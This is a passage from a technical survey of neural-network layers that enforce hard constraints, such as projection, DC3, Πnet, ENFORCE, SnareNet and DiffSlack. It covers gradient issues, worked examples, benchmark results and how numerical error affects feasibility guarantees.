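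### Why the training signal vanishes

The zero derivative at r = 3 is correct, since a small change in r leaves the output y at 1, but it can still stop training. Suppose the best output for this input is 0.5 and the loss is (y − 0.5)². The loss has slope 1 at y = 1, so lowering y would reduce the loss. But multiplying that slope by the layer's derivative gives a slope of 0 with respect to r, so this example contributes nothing to the next weight update. Other examples may move r below 1, since all inputs share the same weights, but this is not guaranteed.

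When a network has several outputs, projecting onto a single linear inequality removes only the component of the gradient perpendicular to the constraint's boundary, but additional active constraints can remove other components. If the constraints are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≤ 1 and the raw output is (3, 2), the projection is the corner (1, 1), and its derivative with respect to the raw output is zero in every direction.

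In *You Shall Pass*, Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt (2023) proved that this affects convex problems with smooth objectives in general, not only projections. The gradient is zero whenever the slope of the task's objective is a combination of vectors perpendicular to the active boundaries. They studied networks that predict the unknown numbers in an optimisation problem, such as the returns on shares, and are trained on the quality of the resulting decision. In their portfolio tests, gradients computed with the exact derivative shrank quickly during training.

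They combine two remedies. One is to compute the gradient as if the feasible set had a smooth, rounded boundary at the current output. This removes only the gradient's component along the line from the output to the raw output. Suppose the output is at the corner (1, 1) and needs to move in the direction (−1, 0) to lower y₁. Removing this step's component along (2, 1), the direction from the corner to the raw output (3, 2), leaves (−0.2, 0.4), so a full step moves the raw output to (2.8, 2.4). Further steps move it around the corner until its first entry falls below 1, and then y₁ starts to fall. The layer still uses the original set to compute its output, so the rounding doesn't affect feasibility.

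Rounding cannot help when there is only one output, because the only direction is the blocked one. The other remedy does work in this case. It adds a penalty α‖y − r‖² to the loss, which pulls the raw output r towards the feasible set. At r = 3 the penalty pulls r down towards 1, and it is zero once r is feasible. Unlike the penalties that give only soft constraints, this one affects how well the network trains but does not affect whether the output is feasible.

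Veviurko and colleagues measured normalised regret (the shortfall from the best possible decision) on a portfolio problem with a non-quadratic objective. Differentiating through the true problem gave a regret of 0.83, replacing that problem with a plain projection gave 0.51, and adding their remedies gave 0.44. Most of the improvement came from the projection, which also cut training time from about 8,000 seconds to about 800.

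Using a different layer, such as soft radial scaling, also helps. In Schneider and Kuhn's ride-sharing test, DC3 and an adapted HardNet served as much demand as the ray-based layers, so only training through the nearest-point projection reduced performance there.

### Differentiating through the solver's steps

Unrolling, an alternative to implicit differentiation, treats the solver's steps as part of the network and uses automatic differentiation to backpropagate through each one. It needs no optimality conditions, but it usually has to store the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Implicit differentiation needs only the final solution, however many steps the solver took.

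Tao, Tong and Tan (2026) show in *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* that ordinary backpropagation amounts to solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each intermediate result of the program. Unrolling a solver for 1,000 steps adds the intermediate results of every step to that system. Implicit differentiation replaces the equations for those steps with the much smaller system from the optimality conditions.

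When the solver stops early, unrolling has the advantage of giving the derivative of the value the program actually returned. The implicit formula assumes an exact solution, so an approximate solution gives only an approximate derivative. Unrolling is therefore reasonable for methods that take only a few steps, while implicit differentiation is preferable for solvers that run close to convergence.

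### Beyond quadratic programs

Deriving the gradient equations by hand for every new kind of constraint would be slow and error-prone. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues automated it with the software package cvxpylayers, described in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019). The user writes a convex problem in CVXPY, a modelling language embedded in Python, and marks which numbers the network will supply. The package then turns the problem into a layer.

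The problem has to follow a set of rules called disciplined parametrized programming. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures* (2024) explains that the rules require every expression to combine functions of known curvature in ways that preserve convexity. They also restrict how the network's numbers enter the problem. For example, such a number may multiply a variable but not another number from the network. Under these rules the layer consists of three maps. The first converts the network's numbers into the solver's standard input, the second is the solver, and the third converts the solver's answer back. Both conversions are affine, meaning linear plus a constant, so their derivatives are simple and only the solver needs implicit differentiation.

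This generality makes cvxpylayers slower. Magoon and colleagues point out that it rewrites a QP as a more general cone program, so it cannot use solvers designed for QPs. Grontas and colleagues tested cvxpylayers and their own layer, Πnet (also written Pinet), as the final projection in the same network. On a problem with 100 variables, both came within about 0.35 per cent of the optimum on average. For a batch of 1,024 inputs, cvxpylayers took 2.6 seconds and Πnet took 0.096 seconds on the same kind of processor. Πnet took 0.014 seconds on a graphics processor, which the tested version of cvxpylayers could not use.

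### Completion and correction

*DC3* (Deep Constraint Completion and Correction; Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) avoids running a full solver. The network outputs only some of the variables, and a completion step computes the rest from the equality constraints. A correction step then reduces violations of the inequality constraints by gradient descent. In the formulas given in *SOMTP* (2024), the correction changes the variables the network output and adjusts the completed ones to match, so the point moves along the surface where the equalities hold.

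For example, let the constraints be y₁ + y₂ = 1 and y₂ ≥ 0, and suppose the network outputs y₁ = 2. Completion gives y₂ = −1, which violates the inequality by 1. The squared violation is (y₁ − 1)², which has slope 2 at y₁ = 2, so a correction step of size 0.1 moves the point to (1.8, −0.8). Each step of this size shrinks the violation by a fifth, so ten steps reduce it to about 0.11 and fifty to about 0.00001. A step size of 0.5 would remove the violation in one step, and any step size above 1 would make it grow.

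DC3 can handle non-convex constraints, which projection onto a convex set cannot. But how feasible an output is depends on the correction steps, and the right step size varies between problems. This explains how DC3 could violate the piecewise constraints in Min and Azizan's experiment. Its training loss includes penalties to keep the raw violations small. *Diffusion-based learning framework for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization with Weighted Bootstrapped Refinement* (2025) writes this loss as the objective plus weighted squares of the violations. These penalties bring back the trade-off between quality and compliance that an enforcement layer is meant to remove.

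However, according to the DC3 poster, DC3 ran 78 times faster than OptNet's solver on convex QPs and 9 times faster than the solver IPOPT on a non-convex problem, with objective values 8 to 11 per cent worse than the optimum.

### Πnet: projection by splitting

Πnet is a projection layer that returns the feasible point nearest to the network's output. Grontas and colleagues add auxiliary variables to split the constraints into two sets that are each easy to project onto, and Πnet alternates between the two sets to reach that point. One is an affine set, the solutions of a system of linear equations, and projecting onto it takes a matrix multiplication. The other is a simple set, such as a box, onto which Πnet projects by clipping.

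For the vehicle with u₁ and u₂ between −1 and 1 and the safety inequality u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, the layer adds a variable s for the sum. The affine set contains all triples (u₁, u₂, s) with s = u₁ + u₂. The box contains all triples with u₁ and u₂ within their bounds and s at most 1. Any triple in both sets gives a feasible command. The same method works for any number of linear constraints, whether or not their rows are independent, and for second-order cones and several other convex shapes.

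An old method, the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, finds the point common to both sets that is nearest to the raw output. It keeps a running point m, with one entry for every original and auxiliary variable, and repeats three operations:

1. Project m onto the affine set, and call the result z.
2. Reflect m through z, which gives 2z − m. Replace the command entries of this point by a weighted average of themselves and the raw output r, namely (2z − m + 2σr)/(1 + 2σ). Then project all the entries onto the simple set, and call the result t.
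3. Replace m by m + ω(t − z).

The numbers σ > 0 and ω between 0 and 2 affect the speed of convergence but not the answer. When z and t agree, the point lies in both sets, and m stops changing. The layer returns the command entries of z.

For the raw output (1, 1), suppose σ = 0.5, ω = 1 and the initial m is (1, 1, 2). This point is already in the affine set, so z = (1, 1, 2). Averaging leaves the commands at 1 and clipping lowers the sum to 1, so t and the new m are both (1, 1, 1). In the second round, the nearest point with a consistent sum is z = (0.67, 0.67, 1.33). The third round gives commands of about 0.56 and the fourth about 0.52, approaching the exact projection (0.5, 0.5). The violation of the safety inequality falls from 1 to 1/3, 1/9 and 1/27, and drops below 0.001 in the eighth round. Since z always lies in the affine set, any equality constraints hold after every round, while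 the inequalities hold only in the limit.

*LMI-Net* (2026) applies the same algorithm to linear matrix inequalities.

For training, Πnet uses implicit differentiation, but on the algorithm's resting point instead of the KKT conditions. Let Φ(m, r) be the result of one round. At convergence m = Φ(m, r), and differentiating both sides gives

(I − ∂Φ/∂m) dm = (∂Φ/∂r) dr.

As in OptNet, the backward pass solves the transposed system once, with the slope of the loss on the right-hand side. An iterative linear solver does this without building the matrix, in up to 25 steps by default, each needing about as much computation as one round of the projection. The result is approximate because the matrix can be singular and because the layer uses the last m instead of the true resting point. Grontas and colleagues compared the result with derivatives estimated from small changes in the raw output, and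 the error fell rapidly as they allowed more steps.

To improve speed, the layer rescales the rows and columns of the constraint matrix to similar lengths, and an automatic procedure chooses σ and the number of rounds. On the larger of the test problems, the two measures together reduced the number of rounds to 50, compared with 350 for automatic tuning alone.

### Tests with 100 and 1,000 variables

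Grontas and colleagues used DC3's benchmark. The small non-convex version of the benchmark has the same form and size as Min and Azizan's problem with 100 variables, and the large version has ten times as many variables and constraints. They counted a solution as optimal if it violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective was within 5 per cent of the solver's. These thresholds are somewhat looser than the ones numerical solvers use. A violation of 0.001 also has no physical meaning unless the constraint has units.

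Πnet met both thresholds comfortably on the vast majority of test problems at both sizes. DC3's objective values were unsatisfactory at both sizes, and its constraint violations were also unsatisfactory on the large problems. JAXopt, a library with a differentiable QP solver for graphics processors, did better than DC3 but clearly worse than Πnet. The table gives median running times for the non-convex problems.

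| Method | 100 variables, one input | 100 variables, 1,024 inputs | 1,000 variables, one input | 1,000 variables, 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | 33 ms | 42 s | 10.2 s | about 3 hours |
| JAXopt | 13 ms | 0.14 s | 58 ms | 19.4 s |
| DC3 | 1.9 ms | 2.0 ms | 1.6 ms | 25 ms |
| Πnet | 5.6 ms | 13 ms | 6.3 ms | 0.28 s |

The comparison of quality is less even than the thresholds suggest. DC3 diverged on the large problem with its default settings, and Grontas and colleagues got it to train only by cutting its correction step size to 10⁻⁸, so the correction may have had little effect. They trained the JAXopt network with a solver tolerance of 0.001 and for only 12 passes through the data, against 50 for Πnet. Even so, training it on the large problem took about 14 hours, while training Πnet took minutes. The results are strong evidence that Πnet is faster to train, but weaker evidence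 about how the other methods would perform with unlimited time and tuning.

A controller usually has to solve one problem at a time, and whether Πnet suits that use depends on the problem. On the small convex version, the QP solver OSQP took 0.6 milliseconds when it could reuse work between problems, while Πnet took 5.5. On small problems with second-order cones, the solver SCS took 0.05 milliseconds and Πnet about 9. But Πnet's running time was steadier on the small non-convex problem, ranging from 5.4 to 7.2 milliseconds, while IPOPT's ranged from 21 to 121. Πnet runs a fixed number of rounds, so its delay is predictable, which supports the assumption that the output arrives on time.

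The benchmark also varies only the right-hand side of the equalities. Because the constraint matrices stay the same, Πnet can prepare its projection onto the affine set once, before deployment. If the matrices change with the input, as they do when a safety inequality depends on the vehicle's position, the layer must repeat this preparation for every input, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of variables.

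### Training with or without the layer

Grontas and colleagues argue against training a network without projection and adding it only at the end, which a developer might do because exact projection can block gradients. If the objective is x·y and the constraint is 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, a network trained without the constraint has no best output and diverges. On the small non-convex benchmark, a network trained with penalties and projected afterwards was 2.2 per cent from the optimum on average, compared with 0.2 per cent for one trained through Πnet for the same time. Longer training improved only the network trained through Πnet.

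Tordesillas and colleagues found the opposite on one of their trajectory problems. Both outcomes are possible, because the gradient vanishes only where the raw outputs fall outside the set in certain directions. In another example from Grontas and colleagues, the constraint is y ≤ x, and the objective is lowest at the infeasible point x + 2, while the best feasible point is x − 2. Projecting the unconstrained answer gives x, which is worse than x − 2. But a network trained through the projection also gets no gradient if its raw output starts above x, as in the r = 3 case. Which approach works better has to be tested on each problem.

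### Planning for several vehicles

Grontas and colleagues also used Πnet to plan the movements of a fleet. The network receives the vehicles' starting and final positions and generates accelerations over time. A simple model of motion turns these into positions and speeds, and the layer projects the complete trajectories. The constraints are the equations of motion, the start and end points, the edges of the workspace, and limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The objective rewards low effort, preferred regions and coverage of the workspace by the whole fleet. With 15 vehicles and 25 time steps, the layer handles 2,280 outputs. A separate test with one vehicle and 750 time steps had about 9,000 variables and constraints.

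The constraints apply to each vehicle separately, so the layer can project all the trajectories in parallel. They don't include collision avoidance, so two vehicles can be in the same place at the same time while satisfying every constraint. Requiring a minimum distance would take more than adding a row to a matrix, because it would link the vehicles, preventing separate projections, and make the constraint set non-convex. If two vehicles swap places, they are far enough apart in both arrangements, but the midpoint between those arrangements puts them in the same place. Grontas and colleagues suggest replacing such a constraint with a sequence of convex approximations, but leave this to future work.

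## Manifolds and non-convex constraints

Convex projection layers cannot handle many requirements, such as a minimum distance between two vehicles. Others come from physics and geometry, where the outputs must satisfy equations. The solutions of smooth equations usually form a manifold, which is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue. With n outputs and k independent equations, the manifold has n − k dimensions. Linear equations give a flat manifold, which is convex. A curved manifold is not convex, because the straight line between two of its points generally leaves it.

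### Three manifolds with exact formulas

Conservation laws give the simplest case. Suppose a network predicts three flows that must sum to 10, and its raw output is (3, 4, 6). These sum to 13, so the layer subtracts a third of the excess from each flow and returns (2, 3, 5), the nearest point with the right total. The feasible set is a plane, and Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025) prove in *ENFORCE* that projection onto a flat set like this never moves two raw outputs further apart, so a small change in the raw output causes only a small change in the result. But the law fixes only the total. The raw output (0, 4, 9) becomes (−1, 3, 8), and if a negative flow is impossible, the designer has to add inequalities.

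Unit vectors describe directions, such as a car's heading. To output one, a projection layer divides the raw output by its length, so (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), the nearest point on the unit circle.

Rotation matrices describe orientations, such as that of a robot's gripper. A 3 × 3 matrix is a rotation if its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and its determinant is 1, which excludes mirror images. To find the nearest rotation to a raw matrix M, the layer computes the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ. Here U and V are rotations or reflections, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative stretch factors in decreasing order. The layer replaces the stretch factors with ones, changing the last to −1 if the result would otherwise be a mirror image:

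R = U · diag(1, 1, det(UVᵀ)) · Vᵀ

The same method works in two dimensions. It turns the matrix with rows (1, −0.5) and (1, 1) into the one with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), a rotation by about 37 degrees.

### Where the nearest point jumps

The formula for unit vectors fails at (0, 0), which is equally near every point of the circle. Close to the centre, it gives an unstable answer. The raw outputs (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are 0.02 apart, yet they project to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), opposite points of the circle. Rotations have the same problem. The 3 × 3 matrix with −1 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has no single nearest rotation, because half-turns about every axis are equally near and no other rotation is nearer.

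*DiffSlack* uses a standard measure, the reach of a set, to identify where nearest-point projection can begin to jump. The reach is the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point in the set. A closed convex set has infinite reach, the unit circle has reach 1, and the region outside a round obstacle has a reach equal to the obstacle's radius. Projection therefore doesn't jump as long as the raw output stays closer to the set than its reach.

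Any layer for unit vectors that accepts every raw output and returns feasible ones unchanged must be discontinuous somewhere, whether or not it returns the nearest point. This follows from the no-retraction theorem in topology. No continuous function maps a disc into its boundary circle while leaving every point of the circle in place, and the same is true of a ball and its surface in any number of dimensions.

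The theorem also implies that no continuous layer can move every point out of a round obstacle while leaving the points outside it alone. If one could, pulling each output straight towards the obstacle's centre until it met the edge would give a continuous map from the obstacle to its edge. This map would leave every point on the edge in place, which the theorem rules out.

A continuous layer is possible if the designer drops one of the assumptions. For instance, the network can output an angle φ, and the layer can return (cos φ, sin φ), which is a unit vector for every φ. Not every non-convex set forces a discontinuity. Some points near a crescent have two nearest points in it, but the crescent has no hole, so a different layer can map the whole plane onto it continuously without moving the points already in it.

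### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a car that has to reach a goal beyond an obstacle in the middle of the road. The car should pass the obstacle on the side where it starts. Let p be the car's lateral starting position and q its lateral position as it passes the obstacle, both measured rightwards from the obstacle's centre. If the car needs 1.5 metres of clearance, q is at most −1.5 when the car starts on the left and at least 1.5 when it starts on the right. If q also varied continuously with p, it would take every value between −1.5 and 1.5, and the car would hit the obstacle from some starting position.

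The paper proves that in some scenarios every continuous policy violates the constraints. A continuous policy can work if the car has room to pass an obstacle always on the same side, or time to stop. Otherwise the correct policy is discontinuous. The paper's algorithm lets the policy output a mixture of several normal distributions, so that left and right can remain separate options instead of being averaged into a course between them.

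The universal approximation theorems for HardNet-Aff and similar layers cover only continuous targets, so they do not apply to this policy. A nearest-point projection can produce the jump, since it maps a raw q of −0.01 to −1.5 and a raw q of 0.01 to 1.5. But a controller recomputes its output many times a second. If noise moves the raw output back and forth across zero, the car may alternate between steering left and right until it reaches the obstacle, even though every output is feasible. To prevent this, the controller has to store its earlier choice, because a layer that depends only on the current raw output will switch sides whenever that output changes sign.

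### Repeated linearisation

Most curved constraints have no exact formula, so the layer has to approach the feasible set in steps. ENFORCE does this for equations c(y) = 0, which may also depend on the input. At the current point yₖ, it replaces the equations with their linear approximation and projects onto the solutions of that:

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹c(yₖ)

The Jacobian matrix J contains the slopes of c with respect to the outputs at yₖ. The layer repeats the step until the violation falls below a chosen tolerance or the number of steps reaches a maximum. If the equations are linear in the outputs, the first step solves them exactly, even if they depend nonlinearly on the input.

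For the unit circle, c(y) = y₁² + y₂² − 1. Starting from (3, 4), the first step leads to (1.56, 2.08). Over five steps the violation falls from 24 to 5.76, 1.23, 0.17, 0.006 and 0.00001. Starting from (0.01, 0), the first step overshoots to about (50, 0), because c is nearly flat near the centre, so its linear approximation reaches zero only far away.

The convergence theorem assumes that c has continuous second derivatives near some feasible point, that J has full row rank there, and that the raw output is sufficiently close to that point. The violation then tends to zero, so enough steps will meet any tolerance. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann stress that this is a local result, and that some violation may remain if the raw output is too far away. Unlike an exact formula, the layer therefore doesn't enforce a hard constraint in the strict sense, which would hold for every setting of the weights,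 because bad weights can put the raw output outside the region that the theorem covers. ENFORCE's training therefore penalises how far the layer moves the output, and it skips the layer whenever the first projection makes the prediction worse.

An inequality g(y) ≤ 0 first has to become an equation. ENFORCE adds an unknown λ and requires √(λ² + g²) − λ + g = 0, which holds exactly when λ ≥ 0, g ≤ 0 and λ or g is zero. In practice it adds a small constant under the root for numerical stability.

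Lastrucci and Schweidtmann tested ENFORCE on an optimisation problem with 200 variables and 150 quadratic equations. Its largest violation was zero to two decimal places, compared with 79 for a penalised network and 497 for a plain one. It came within 6 per cent of the objective value found by the solver IPOPT, and took 0.14 seconds instead of 3.4. *Only Project Once* (2026) reports a harder case where the single equality constraint was itself a neural network. Only one of the ENFORCE training runs finished, and that one ran out of memory in testing because the layer took more steps.

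### Accuracy under a physical law

One of ENFORCE's engineering tests models a distillation process that uses a liquid salt to separate the refrigerant mixture R-410A. The network is trained on simulations of the process, and its outputs must satisfy nonlinear thermodynamic equations. KKT-HardNet, an earlier layer, uses Newton's method to solve the KKT conditions of the projection.

| Method | Mean squared error | Largest violation | Training time |
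|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.003 | 105 s |
| KKT-HardNet | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | below 10⁻⁷ | 38,631 s |
| ENFORCE | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁷ | 391 s |

Satisfying the equations did not improve accuracy. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann emphasise that ENFORCE's error was about a thousandth of KKT-HardNet's, but it was also about 1.6 times the plain network's.

Under the linear conservation law, if the true flows are (2.5, 3, 4.5), projecting (3, 4, 6) to (2, 3, 5) cuts the squared error from 3.5 to 0.5. This reduction of 3 equals the squared distance that the output moved. A projection onto a flat set can remove only the part of the error that breaks the law, and in the distillation test the plain network's average violation was already just 0.0002. Training through a layer also leads to different weights, which may be better or worse.

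ENFORCE did better on other problems. When the networks fitted a rapidly oscillating curve from 100 points, it reduced the average percentage error from 0.34 to 0.06. On a problem of blending sulphur-containing streams, its squared error was 61, compared with 64 for the plain network, which is within the variation between runs. However, the largest violation of the equations fell from 7.4 to below 10⁻⁷.

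### Damped steps

HardNet++ and SnareNet handle inequalities without extra unknowns. Both take constraints of the form bˡ ≤ c(y) ≤ bᵘ and compute a vector r(y), which contains, for each constraint, the excess over the upper limit, minus the shortfall below the lower limit, or zero. The step is

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r(yₖ),

where ε is a positive damping number. The two papers write the step differently, but the formulas are algebraically the same.

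*SnareNet* (Chu, Boukas and Udell, 2026) uses two overlapping discs to show why HardNet-Aff's rule does not carry over to curved constraints. The discs have radius 1.5 and centres at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the output has to lie in both. The raw output (−1, 0) is at the centre of the first disc but 2 away from the centre of the second. HardNet-Aff's rule would keep the distance to the first centre at 0 while reducing the distance to the second to 1.5, which is impossible. Damped steps can change the first distance. With ε = 1, the squared distance to the second centre initially exceeds its limit by 1.75, then by 0.27, 0.044, 0.008 and 0.001 after successive steps, as the point approaches (−0.5, 0), the nearest feasible one.

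Goertzen and colleagues prove that the steps converge under three conditions. Let V be half the sum of the squared violations. The gradient of V must not change faster than some rate L, the constraint functions must not change faster than some rate G, and the squared length of V's gradient must be at least 2μV for some positive μ. The last condition means that V is never flat where a constraint is violated. If a feasible point exists and ε is greater than L/2, V shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step.

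Obstacles break this condition. In Goertzen and colleagues' test, a vehicle at position (x, y) has to satisfy 0.51x² + 0.91y² ≥ 1. At the obstacle's centre the violation is 1 but the constraint's gradient is zero, so the layer has no direction in which to move the position. The no-retraction theorem shows that no choice of ε can avoid such failures. Each step is continuous and leaves feasible points unchanged, so if the steps converged at a uniform rate from every starting point, their limit would be a continuous layer of the kind the theorem rules out. The guarantee can hold only for raw outputs in a region that excludes the points where the condition fails.

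The test problem was to plan ten steps for a unicycle, with 50 variables and 80 constraints. The layer took 500 damped steps each time. The table gives the largest violations over 100 starting positions.

| Constraint | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations of motion | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Limits on commands | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Obstacle | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

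On average, HardNet++'s plans had objective values 1.4 per cent above the optimum, and DC3's were 13.6 per cent above it. The theorem guarantees that the violation eventually becomes arbitrarily small, but after 500 steps the violation in the equations of motion was still 0.058. This matters for safety because the planned positions clear the obstacle, but the planned commands do not lead exactly to those positions.

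SnareNet lets the designer choose the tolerance, and its layer normally stops once the violation is within it, though Chu and colleagues do not prove that this always happens. During training they first loosen the constraints until the untrained network satisfies them, then tighten them gradually. On problems with 100 variables and 50 convex quadratic inequalities, the largest violation of the equality constraints averaged 8 × 10⁻⁵ with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and 7 × 10⁻¹³ with a tolerance of 10⁻¹². *Convex-SKM-Net* (2026) reran SnareNet on a separate task with a tolerance of 0.001, and the largest violation across 1,024 test outputs was 0.0009. Gradual tightening also cut the average gap to the optimum on that task from 13.1 to 6.2 per cent.

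The method struggles when constraints far outnumber outputs. On a problem with 576 constraints and 128 outputs, *Only Project Once* found that each step removed only about 2 per cent of the violation. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes about 340 steps. The researchers allowed five, which leaves about 90 per cent of the violation, and all ten training runs diverged. More steps might have helped, but the same paper cites an experiment with 500 constraints and 100 outputs in which SnareNet did not converge within 100 steps.

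### Slack variables that the network predicts

DiffSlack turns each inequality g(y) ≤ 0 into the equation g(y) + s² = 0, where s is a slack variable. Any solution satisfies the inequality, because g(y) = −s² is never positive. The network predicts the slack variables along with its ordinary outputs, and the layer then applies damped linearised steps to both. These steps penalise changes to the ordinary outputs more heavily, so the slack variables absorb part of the correction.

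A good prediction of the slack variable s prevents needless corrections. Suppose the constraint y ≤ 1 is written as y + s² = 1, and the raw output y = 0.4 is already feasible. If the network predicts s = 0.775, then s² is about 0.6, the equation holds and the layer leaves y unchanged. If s starts at zero, the left side is 0.6 too small, and small changes in s have no first-order effect on it, so an undamped step moves y all the way to the boundary at 1. Training therefore starts with the layer off, while the network learns to predict the slack and keep its violations small.

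The convergence result is again local. It requires smooth constraints, a Jacobian whose smallest singular value stays above some positive number, and a raw output close enough to the solutions of the equations. These conditions are not always met in the main experiment. The network plans a path of 40 points for a vehicle among eight obstacles, subject to 120 collision constraints, 40 limits on curvature and 40 on point spacing. The layer takes at most 50 steps and aims for a tolerance of 0.001. The table gives results for 20,000 test scenes, each generated to have at least one feasible path.

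| Method | Collision-free paths | Time per path |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid A*, a search algorithm | 98.8% | 12.3 s |
| DiffSlack | 93.8% | 0.098 s |
| DC3, 100 steps | 86.4% | 0.203 s |
| ENFORCE | 84.1% | 0.110 s |
| Penalised network | 72.7% | 0.0002 s |

DiffSlack was the best of the learned methods, but about 1,240 of its paths had collisions. Some of these may have occurred because the constraints approximate the vehicle by three circles and smooth the obstacles' corners, while the test checked exact shapes. The paper also shows two cases in which the layer stopped before it satisfied the constraints. In one, moving a few points out of an obstacle bent the path too sharply and spread the points too far apart, and the layer could not correct this in its remaining steps. In the other, the raw path ran through a cluster of obstacles with no passable gap. More steps would not have helped,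 because small corrections cannot move a path across an obstacle to a different route. Whether the layer can find a feasible path therefore depends on whether the network's raw path passes the obstacles on the left or the right.

### Mapping to a ball, and bisection

Homeomorphic projection avoids linearisation by deforming the feasible set into a ball. As *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* describes it, developers first train an invertible network whose forward direction maps the ball to the feasible set. At run time, the layer applies the inverse to an infeasible raw output and searches along the line from the resulting point to the ball's centre. It tests the midpoint by mapping it back and checking the constraints, keeps the half of the line that contains the boundary, and repeats.

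The guarantee holds only if a continuous, invertible map can turn the feasible set into a ball, so the set must be in one piece and have no holes. This excludes a road with an obstacle in the middle, as well as the concentric circles and the two moons, which are two of the four non-convex shapes in *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026). The more the learned map distorts distances, the farther the result can be from the best feasible point.

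The learned map can also be wrong. Chu and colleagues tested homeomorphic projection on their quadratic problems, whose feasible sets are convex. It produced no violations with 10 inequalities, but with 50 it violated 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 22.36 over five runs. These figures would result if one run violated all 50 inequalities throughout and the other four violated none. One possible cause is a map that sends the ball's centre to an infeasible point, which leaves the search without a feasible endpoint.

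Bisection projection, a later method, does not use the ball. According to *DiffSlack*, an auxiliary network predicts a point inside the feasible set, and the layer searches along the straight line between that point and the raw output. This works for general closed and bounded sets, including ones with holes. If the obstacle is a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), the predicted point is (2, 0) and the raw output is (−0.5, 0), then the first midpoint, (0.75, 0), is inside the obstacle. The next two, (1.375, 0) and (1.0625, 0), are outside it, and further tests approach (1, 0). The feasible point nearest to the raw output is (−1, 0), on the other side of the obstacle, so the auxiliary network's prediction has determined on which side the car passes.

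For inequality constraints, the linearised methods ENFORCE, HardNet++, SnareNet and DiffSlack approach the feasible set from outside, so stopping them early leaves a violation. Bisection always keeps a point that has passed the constraint check, so stopping it early only leaves that point further from the boundary than necessary. This holds only if the auxiliary network's point is feasible. The layer can check that before it starts, but if the check fails, it needs another source of a feasible point.

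## Whether the guarantee survives numerical computation

The first premise of the safety argument is that the layer returns a feasible output on time, and this has to hold in running code. The proofs behind the layers assume exact arithmetic, and some also assume infinitely many steps. A real program rounds numbers, stops after finitely many steps, and sometimes receives constraints that no output can satisfy.

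### Four strengths of guarantee

Published methods offer four kinds of feasibility guarantee. The table groups the main methods by kind, assuming that arithmetic is exact and that each method's conditions hold, such as HardNet-Aff's rank condition.

| Strength of guarantee | What holds for the output | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Exact at every step | No violation, wherever the computation stops | HardNet-Aff, CAffNet, RAYEN, soft radial projection, decision rules |
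| Exact only in the limit | The violation tends to zero as the steps continue | Πnet, LMI-Net, OptNet's interior-point solver, HardNet++ |
| Within a stated tolerance | The violation is below a chosen number | ENFORCE, SnareNet and DiffSlack, when they pass their stopping test |
| Observed in tests | The violations were small or absent on the inputs tried | DC3, penalised networks |

Grontas and colleagues write that Πnet's output always lies in the feasible set, but they acknowledge that after a finite number of iterations only the equalities are guaranteed to hold. Their convergence proof also assumes strict feasibility, which roughly means that some point satisfies the inequalities by some margin. They count a violation below 10⁻⁵ as high accuracy and see little benefit in reducing it further.

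A stopping test like ENFORCE's can turn a guarantee that holds only in the limit into one that holds within a tolerance. If the steps run out before the output passes the test, the output has no guarantee, and the system needs a fallback command.

Evidence from tests alone is much weaker. If a layer shows no violations on 1,024 random inputs, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its violation rate is about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a controller that makes 50 decisions a second would violate the constraint about every seven seconds. The limit applies only if the inputs in use resemble the test inputs.

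### Rounding error and safety margins

Computers store most numbers approximately, so even the formula layers are not quite exact. In double precision, the usual format for scientific work, the relative rounding error of one operation is at most 2⁻⁵³, or about 10⁻¹⁶. In single precision, common on graphics processors and microcontrollers, the limit is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Under the constraint u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0.3, for example, the command (0.1, 0.2) lies on the boundary, but the double-precision numbers nearest to 0.1 and 0.2 add up to slightly more than 0.3. This problem often arises in projection layers because they move every infeasible output to the boundary.

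A violation of 10⁻¹⁷ is harmless, but some calculations magnify rounding errors. Solving equations with a matrix can multiply relative errors by about its condition number κ, the ratio of its largest singular value (stretch factor) to its smallest. For the matrix A of the nearly parallel constraints y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + 0.01·y₂ ≤ 4, κ is about 200. HardNet-Aff's formula inverts A Aᵀ, whose condition number is κ², about 40,000. In single precision, the relative error of the correction could then reach about 0.002.

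Designers can allow for numerical errors with a safety margin. If the requirement is u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 and the numerical error in the sum never exceeds 0.001, the layer can enforce u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0.999 instead. This requires a proven bound on the error, and a guarantee that holds only in the limit doesn't provide one for a fixed number of iterations. The margin also shrinks the feasible set and can empty it when the constraints are already tight. An equality such as y₁ + y₂ = 1 has no stricter version and so can't have a margin, which means the rest of the safety argument has to tolerate small errors in it.

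### Empty sets and singular matrices

In some physical states no feasible output exists, but many layers return an output anyway. If the limits are y ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1, HardNet-Aff's formula turns a raw output of 1.5 into 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, which breaks both limits but looks like an ordinary answer. Magoon and colleagues state that their layer assumes a feasible program. Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond NaN*, found that qpth, the solver library they used for OptNet layers, returned a wrong answer without warning when the inequalities conflicted, while CVXPY reported the same problem as infeasible.

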